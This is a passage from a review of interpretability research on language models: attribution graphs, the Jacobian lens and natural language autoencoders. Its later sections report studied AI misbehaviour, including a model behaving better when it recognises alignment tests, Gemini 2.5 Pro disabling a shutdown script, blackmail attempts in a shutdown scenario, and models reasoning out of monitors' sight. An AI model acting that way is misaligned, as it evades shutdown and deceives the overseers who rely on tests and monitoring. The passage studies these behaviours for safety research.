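The total is 10, so the feature is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 4, so the feature would be inactive. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of all such contributions, from the prompt's tokens to the predicted token.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert the inputs of each node to shares that add up to 1. "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input in the example. If "Dallas" supplied 0.7 of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" would count for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

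$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features that do the same job on this prompt. In one graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym the model was writing. They grouped the features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

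Everything so far describes the substitute. To test whether it also holds for Claude, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or activate a group of features in Claude and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They settled the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since many texts mention both cities.

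The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate features that raise the score of "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Claude to name other state capitals, but it hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, Claude gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

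These effects are consistent with two separate routes to "Austin", but a swap experiment gives better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. The later part of the network must have used the represented state to find the capital, so the Texas features pass the content test for representation. Swaps also worked for places other than US states, but they needed stronger activation, perhaps because those places' features fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

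This is a good example of what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, although the swap changed the answer to only one wording of the question. The experiment also doesn't show how often Claude takes the two-step route, since the shortcut was active even here. But it shows that a model can chain two facts without writing down the intermediate one, which the fine-tuned models of Dai and colleagues mostly failed to do with newly learned facts.

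### A rhyme word before the line begins

For the second result, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, they had expected it to write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

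The researchers found that at the token for the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" were activating features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the last word, several tokens later. They also contributed to the earlier word "like", through features for comparisons, which helped set up a phrase that could end with an animal's name. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the words in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit".

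To see where the intervention mattered, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", at one token of the poem at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This suggests that activating a feature for a word doesn't simply make the model write that word. If it did, intervening at later tokens should have worked at least as well.

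The replacement also changed whole lines. In 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Claude originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. Injecting "rabbit" into a poem about rain produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so that feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

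It is reasonable to call this planning if that means a representation of a later word affects the words before it, without the model necessarily considering whole lines in advance. Training can produce this without directly rewarding plans, because later tokens can attend to the line break, and information stored there helps to predict them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because Claude doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

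### One operation in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Claude finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had three parts that the researchers could change independently: the operation (finding an antonym), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

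The antonym features resemble the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, but here the researchers could also trace the surrounding steps. The match between languages was incomplete. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. The synonym swap also used six times the features' normal strength, though the answer changed at about four times, so it calls for the same caution as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

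Claude also used parts of the addition mechanism in other contexts. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 helped it predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, since the journal's volume numbers count up from 1959 (1959 + 36 = 1995). This reuse would be surprising if Claude stored each answer separately in a large table.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The results therefore establish that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but nobody can use them to calculate what percentage of its behaviour has been explained.

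The transcoder is one source of the gap. Its average reconstruction error on Claude, adjusted for the size of the activations, was 21.7%. The error was 11.5% in a smaller test model with 18 layers, but when Ameisen and colleagues ran that model with the transcoder in place and no error nodes to correct it, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Error nodes can also hide a mechanism completely. On a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where Claude's refusal came from.

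Fixing the attention weights also means that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head directs attention to the earlier "Sally", which helps the model predict the name. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention went there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed Claude copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

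Ordinary graphs also leave out inactive features, although these can matter. In Claude, features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why Claude makes up an answer about somebody obscure, a researcher has to find out why those "can't answer" features were inactive.

The connections that do appear in a graph are hypotheses of varying quality. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. The substitute model also mostly got the direction of a change right one layer later (its cosine similarity with the original model's change was about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For the case studies, the researchers typically tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the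 largest effect. This is acceptable for showing that an effect exists, but it makes the effect look more reliable than testing a prediction fixed in advance would.

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so understanding it takes considerable time and effort, even for a prompt of a dozen words. What someone learns from one prompt may not apply to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve.

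### Extending and testing the method

Several later projects address these gaps. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through neurons instead of learned features, which avoids reconstruction error. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) addresses attention in GPT-2, using one transcoder for queries and another for keys. The score for how much one token attends to another then becomes a sum over pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally example, one pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The number of pairs makes this difficult, since 10 to 20 active features on each side produce 100 to 400 pairs for every two positions.

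Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a case that researchers already understood by other means. More such tests would be useful, because researchers have no known mechanism to compare a graph with when they trace a new prompt.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic worked on a description of a model that would hold for all prompts, like a program's source code. The obvious approach is to list the weights between features without reference to any text, but this list can include large weights between features that are never active together, because the features' directions overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these weights went unused over millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer small enough to study every such weight, and scored each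 by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the predictions. The return to a one-layer model three years after *Towards Monosemanticity* suggests that a complete account of a production model is still far off.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already dropped a complete account as its main aim. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the team's turn to "pragmatic interpretability", citing disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including the team's own. Sparse autoencoders and related methods still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. Removing a component gives unclear results because other parts of the model compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do. The behaviour that now matters most for safety involves long written reasoning and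 tool use over many steps, while an attribution graph explains only one token.

The DeepMind team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers took a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without anything close to a full explanation of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction. The DeepMind team concedes that the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, but doubts it.

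In another example, DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. Its written reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so the researchers could explain the behavior without examining its activations.

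*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also suggests why partial success is possible. Networks seem to have some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability research has made progress on the legible structure but little on the messy rules. This fits well with the Dallas graph, which has a readable chain, a shortcut beside it, and error nodes.

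Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey emphasizes urgency more than the DeepMind team did. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, so reading what they write catches less. There have also been incidents, including attacks by Claude models on outside computer systems, and explaining them often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted. The Dallas result showed the problem on a small scale, because "Texas" appears nowhere in the text.

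### The case still made for full reverse-engineering

Neither laboratory claims that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. The DeepMind team calls it "one bet among several" and asks researchers to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks. Some readers objected to that standard. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have said beforehand what their theories would be used for. Another answered that most progress comes from modest steps. A third, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The appeal to Newton is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the open-ended projects that failed. But the objection has some merit, because the DeepMind team recommends checking after about two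 weeks whether a line of exploration is working, and some good ideas will fail that check.

A stronger argument is that partial methods can never show that a mechanism is absent. The Dallas experiment shows that a two-step route exists, but no number of such findings would rule out some other route. Ruling out a hidden mechanism for deception requires explaining nearly everything the network does, or at least bounding how much the unexplained remainder could do. The DeepMind team is willing to leave the messy remainder unexplained or to work on bounding it, but nobody has yet shown how to bound it in a production model.

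Whether a full account is feasible depends partly on the dispute over neurons. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to examine large numbers of the original neurons and circuits, and reports that findings in models with up to trillions of parameters are similar to those for Qwen3-32B. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, and the company held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

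Even if neurons are readable, a researcher still has to explain where attention goes and how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine. There is reason to doubt that this can be done, since a collection published in January 2026 consists of models that remained uninterpreted despite having fewer than 1,500 parameters each. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are still working on the problem.

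## Reading concepts a model holds but does not write

Researchers had to build an attribution graph for a single prompt to find the unwritten concept "Texas" between Dallas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, a way to read such concepts that takes much less work, and used it mainly on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that a small part of Claude's activations, made up of concepts it could put into words, strongly influences its answers to multi-step questions. They compared this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists consider the basis of conscious thought.

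### A lens made from derivatives

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it already used the last layer's directions. The Jacobian lens instead measures how the two layers are connected. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ would change the final layer, $L$, at each position $j$ from there to the end of the text. For each pair of positions, this gives a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text, then apply the usual rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

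$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ i\le j}\ \frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but that matrix is trained instead of computed from derivatives.

Averaging over many prompts keeps what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, and mostly removes what follows from it in one context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening Claude's representation of a spider raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 on all 1,000 prompts. It also raises the score of "8" by 3, but only on the ten prompts that ask about legs. The average effect is 0.5 on "spider" and 0.03 on "8", so the lens reads the representation as "spider".

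The lens gives every token its own direction in each layer, called the token's *J-lens vector*. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these vectors could probably describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, typically no more than 25, and only with positive weights. They call the set of activations that such sums can produce the *J-space*. The closest such sum to a real activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

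The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the next token. In between, they often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Claude read code with a fault that nobody had pointed out, the top words included "ERROR". In another test, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top word in many layers was "orange". When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. Claude's written output contained only the sentence about the painting.

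### From spider to ant

All of this passes only the decoding test for representation. For the content test, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts. They measure how much of each J-lens vector the activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. With the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix $V$, and $V^{+}$ as its pseudoinverse, the new activation is

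$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 4 of "ant".

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When researchers swapped the unspoken middle concept, spider, for another animal, it answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the middle concept for a random one of the same type made the answer matching the new concept the most probable in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

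The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether swapping "spider" changes the answer directly because its vector contains a little of "8". Swaps of the middle concept took effect at earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so Claude evidently used "spider" before it had computed "8".

The same edit can also change the answers to several questions. After the edit replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that it also named the yuan as the currency. The Dallas experiment changed the answer to only one wording of one question. Here, different computations used the same altered concept, which is closer to what Beckmann and Queloz mean by state-of-the-world understanding.

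The swap works less reliably than the France example suggests. In 192 trials with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of a number may not line up with the vector for the number's token, but the swaps can't distinguish these explanations.

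### The verbalizable part of a concept

A concept's vector contains much more than the J-lens can read. To find out which part matters, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance.

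They tested each part on a simple task, in which Claude silently picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. They also did a similar split for the hidden middle step of 90 two-step questions, where the J-lens part held roughly 10–15% of the variance. The table gives the share of trials in which a swap succeeded:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five (%) | Two-step question: new answer first (%) |
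|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88 | 60 |
| The J-lens part of the concept's vector | 59 | 61 |
| The remainder | 5 | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held fixed | 0 | 6 |

When the researchers changed only the remainder, later layers could use it to rebuild the concept in a form that the lens reads. This accounts for most of the remainder's effect, which nearly disappeared when the researchers prevented the rebuilding (last row).

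For the naming task, they scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. The 59% and 5% therefore compare two directions at equal strength, and don't measure how much each part contributes to an ordinary answer. Still, a direction that holds 93% of a concept's variance has almost no influence on which sport Claude names, so ranking the parts of an activation by size would put the less influential part first.

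### What Claude can do without these contents

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens Claude was likely to write next, to avoid blocking the answer. Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But when they removed the vectors over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

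Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. This holds for multiple-choice questions, but on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself, Claude also fell below Haiku 4.5. Recall seems to survive best when Claude can choose from listed answers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

Their clearest example of the division uses a passage in Spanish. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" over the words of the question and gave Claude several tasks:

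| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, including those the swap did not affect. Claude must also represent the language in some other form, which it uses to continue the text.

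Claude can break lines at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers in the J-space while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

This may help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a 1 when adding 36 and 59, although it had used a different method. If a model's explanations draw on the J-space and its routine calculations take place outside it, the explanations can easily differ from the calculations. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, make this connection in their commentary, but add that there is still little evidence for it.

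### Qwen and looped models

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, separates four claims in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. He finds the evidence overwhelming that models have a "cognitive space" that holds intermediate results, and he accepts that the Jacobian lens reads this space better than the logit lens does. He is only somewhat persuaded that the Jacobian lens is useful in practice, and expects it to suggest explanations more often than confirm them. He takes no strong position on whether the space resembles the brain's global workspace.

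Nanda and two junior researchers tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swaps had only a weak effect on which item the model named. The model had moderate success at holding a concept while copying text, and the multilingual results also replicated. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, either because this model is weaker or because the team made a mistake.

The two-step questions gave an ambiguous result, because swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. For example, a model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capitals and get Paris, without identifying the country as a separate step. The difference in layers between the two kinds of swap is evidence against this explanation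 for Sonnet 4.5, but it remains possible for Qwen.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, September 2026) tested two models with an unusual design. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, with 3.5 billion, repeats a core of four layers (16 times in these tests). Both can therefore do much more computation before writing a word than their number of distinct layers suggests.

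The lens worked on both, but only over short distances, so Wang and Reid had to fit separate lenses for different stages. When Ouro processed a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop's readout contained words such as "boots" and "footwear". From the second loop on, it contained "Italy". Huginn wrongly answered a version of this riddle with "the Euro", and its readouts contained almost no trace of Italy at any depth. This suggests that Huginn missed the step of identifying the country, whereas Marcus and Davis had to guess why GPT-3 went wrong about the grape juice.

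Swapping a concept and repeating the swap in every remaining loop changed the answer as intended in 38% of trials on Ouro, about the same as the 42% that Wang and Reid measured on Qwen. Swapping it in the second loop alone succeeded in 21%, partly because later loops recomputed the original concept. On Huginn, the swap succeeded in 13%, although Huginn also answered fewer than half of the questions correctly without any intervention.

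Not all of the results from Claude carried over to other models. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that somebody might have implanted a thought, then added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" while Claude read the prompt. Claude named the concept in most trials. In Wang and Reid's tests, neither Qwen nor Huginn could do this, and Ouro's top answer was correct in 31% of trials.

Wang and Reid also point out that because the lens consists entirely of effects on the output, it can't detect information that a model holds but isn't currently using. A model may therefore have a concept that is missing from the readout. This slightly weakens the explanation of Huginn's mistake, since the model may have represented Italy without using it.

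### A by-product of how models learn?

Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and they took this as a sign that the network broadcasts these concepts widely. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, offer another possible explanation in Dehaene and colleagues. The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so perhaps it was bound to find directions with large effects.

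Nanda suggests how training might tie concepts to words without the model needing to "think in words". Many parts of a network need to use the same direction for "basketball", but any direction would do. During training, different texts push this direction in different ways. Some push it towards the direction that makes the model write "basketball". Because that direction is the same every time, these pushes add up while the others cancel out. On this account, the link to words is a by-product of training on text, but the network would still use the concepts.

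The by-product explanation works well for the experiment in which Claude names a different sport, because the method selects the vector for "rugby" for its tendency to make the model say "rugby". It works less well for the experiments in which the vector for "ant" leads to "6", the number of legs an ant has, and the vector for "French" leads to "Bonjour", because the method doesn't select the vectors for these effects. Butlin and his co-authors agree that nobody could have predicted the effects from the definition of the lens.

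They doubt the stronger claim that the J-space is a single system. Its concepts might become available and influence later layers through many separate mechanisms, some for arithmetic and others for creative writing. They accept that some set of representations is privileged, and they see signs that these representations also form a unified stream, in which current contents affect what enters next, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Global workspace theory requires still more, including specialised modules that all receive the same information. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules and have not identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

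### Likenesses to the brain, and the question of consciousness

Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory that Gurnee and colleagues tested. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes. The two scientists list several similarities between this workspace and the J-space (Dehaene and colleagues). Both hold a small selection of information that the system can report and use for many purposes, and routine tasks can proceed without either.

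Their theory also predicts that entry into the workspace is sudden. At their suggestion, Gurnee and colleagues added tests of this and of the limits on what the J-space can hold. In one test, they blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. About 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other.

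The J-space also differs clearly from the brain's workspace. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, whereas an ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to use special neurons with long connections, but the J-space consists of directions that share their dimensions with everything else. Its capacity also seems larger, with about 25 vectors active at a time compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of those vectors are near-synonyms. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at once across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Claude can compensate for this limit because attention gives it access to everything earlier in the text.

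None of these sources concludes that Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish conscious access, meaning that information is available for report and reasoning, from subjective experience, on which they take no position. Dehaene and Naccache reject this distinction. They think being conscious of something is just its entry into the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. They find many of the ingredients of consciousness in Claude but urge caution, because it has no body, no lasting memory of events and probably no continuous sense of self. Butlin and his co-authors call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has found in language models. They remain highly uncertain about experience and raise its probability only modestly. Nanda writes that the paper didn't change his view much.

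### Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens returns a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes activations in whole sentences instead.

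A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word's embedding and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards them for a small error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\,\cdot\mid h)$$

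A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations, but it passes them through a list of features instead of a text. The verbalizer (AV) writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation as input, so it and the reconstructor (AR) first train on summaries of the text that led to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training they account for 60–80%. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also become more informative during training.

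The loss does not require the sentences to be true or even readable, so the two copies might develop a private code, for example by hiding information in the order of the sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in what the sentences mean.

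They also used the descriptions to change what a model writes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet that had revealed rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to Claude's activation made Claude end the line with the new rhyme about half the time. Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely.

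A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a token in that formula. The resulting edit made odd answers much more common, although the edited words included no number. This is good evidence that the description had captured how Claude represented the reward.

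### Checking for invented detail

The descriptions often contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the texts. Claims about a general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

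The reconstructor provides another check, because deleting a claim that reflects something in the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to judge any single claim this way.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can read. A claim such as "the model suspects a trick" can't be checked against the text. A good reconstruction doesn't show that such a claim is true either, because an activation depends heavily on the preceding text, and a verbalizer could do fairly well by describing that text and guessing the rest. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, avoids calling implausible descriptions false for a related reason. If a description of an activation from a baking recipe mentions dogs, it is probably wrong, but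 nobody can rule out that the model represented dogs at that point.

Researchers can still test what a description implies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

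In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph then showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude was reading the question. In both cases, the hypothesis came from the descriptions and the evidence for it came from other sources.

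### Solving more without written steps

These methods matter most when a model's written reasoning leaves out something important. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but its readouts contained "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

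Nanda warns that removing these vectors may simply keep Claude from writing words such as "test", which would change what it writes next. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that an unwritten suspicion had been restraining Claude. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of suspicion in the same scenario when Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about being suspicious. One of their descriptions included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

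A model's written reasoning is easiest to monitor when the model can't solve the problem without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before writing a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it start the next step from the first layer again. The removal experiments fit this account, since Sonnet 4.5 without its most active J-lens vectors did much better on mathematical word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps can apparently take over part of the J-space's role, which suggests that a model that writes fewer steps has to hold more of them internally.

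GPT-3 could hold very few concepts without writing them down. Even with worked examples in the prompt, it usually failed at problems such as 6+(4×8). Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 correctly without writing any steps. In the Jacobian lens's rankings, 21 reached the top first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used each number at these depths. Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfect on the two-step factual questions, again without written steps. Among the Claude models Gurnee and colleagues compared, larger ones tended to be better at holding a concept or a calculation in their activations while copying unrelated text.

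These comparisons use different tests and, for Opus 4.5, a single worked example, so they don't show how fast the ability is growing. But they fit Nanda's argument that larger and more capable models can do more in one pass, and that the best current ones can do two or three steps of arithmetic. He expects that monitoring written reasoning will eventually stop working, because a model could become able to complete the most worrying steps without writing them down. Models trained to reason in vectors instead of words could be even harder to monitor, because their representations might drift away from the vocabulary that both the lens and the autoencoder depend on.
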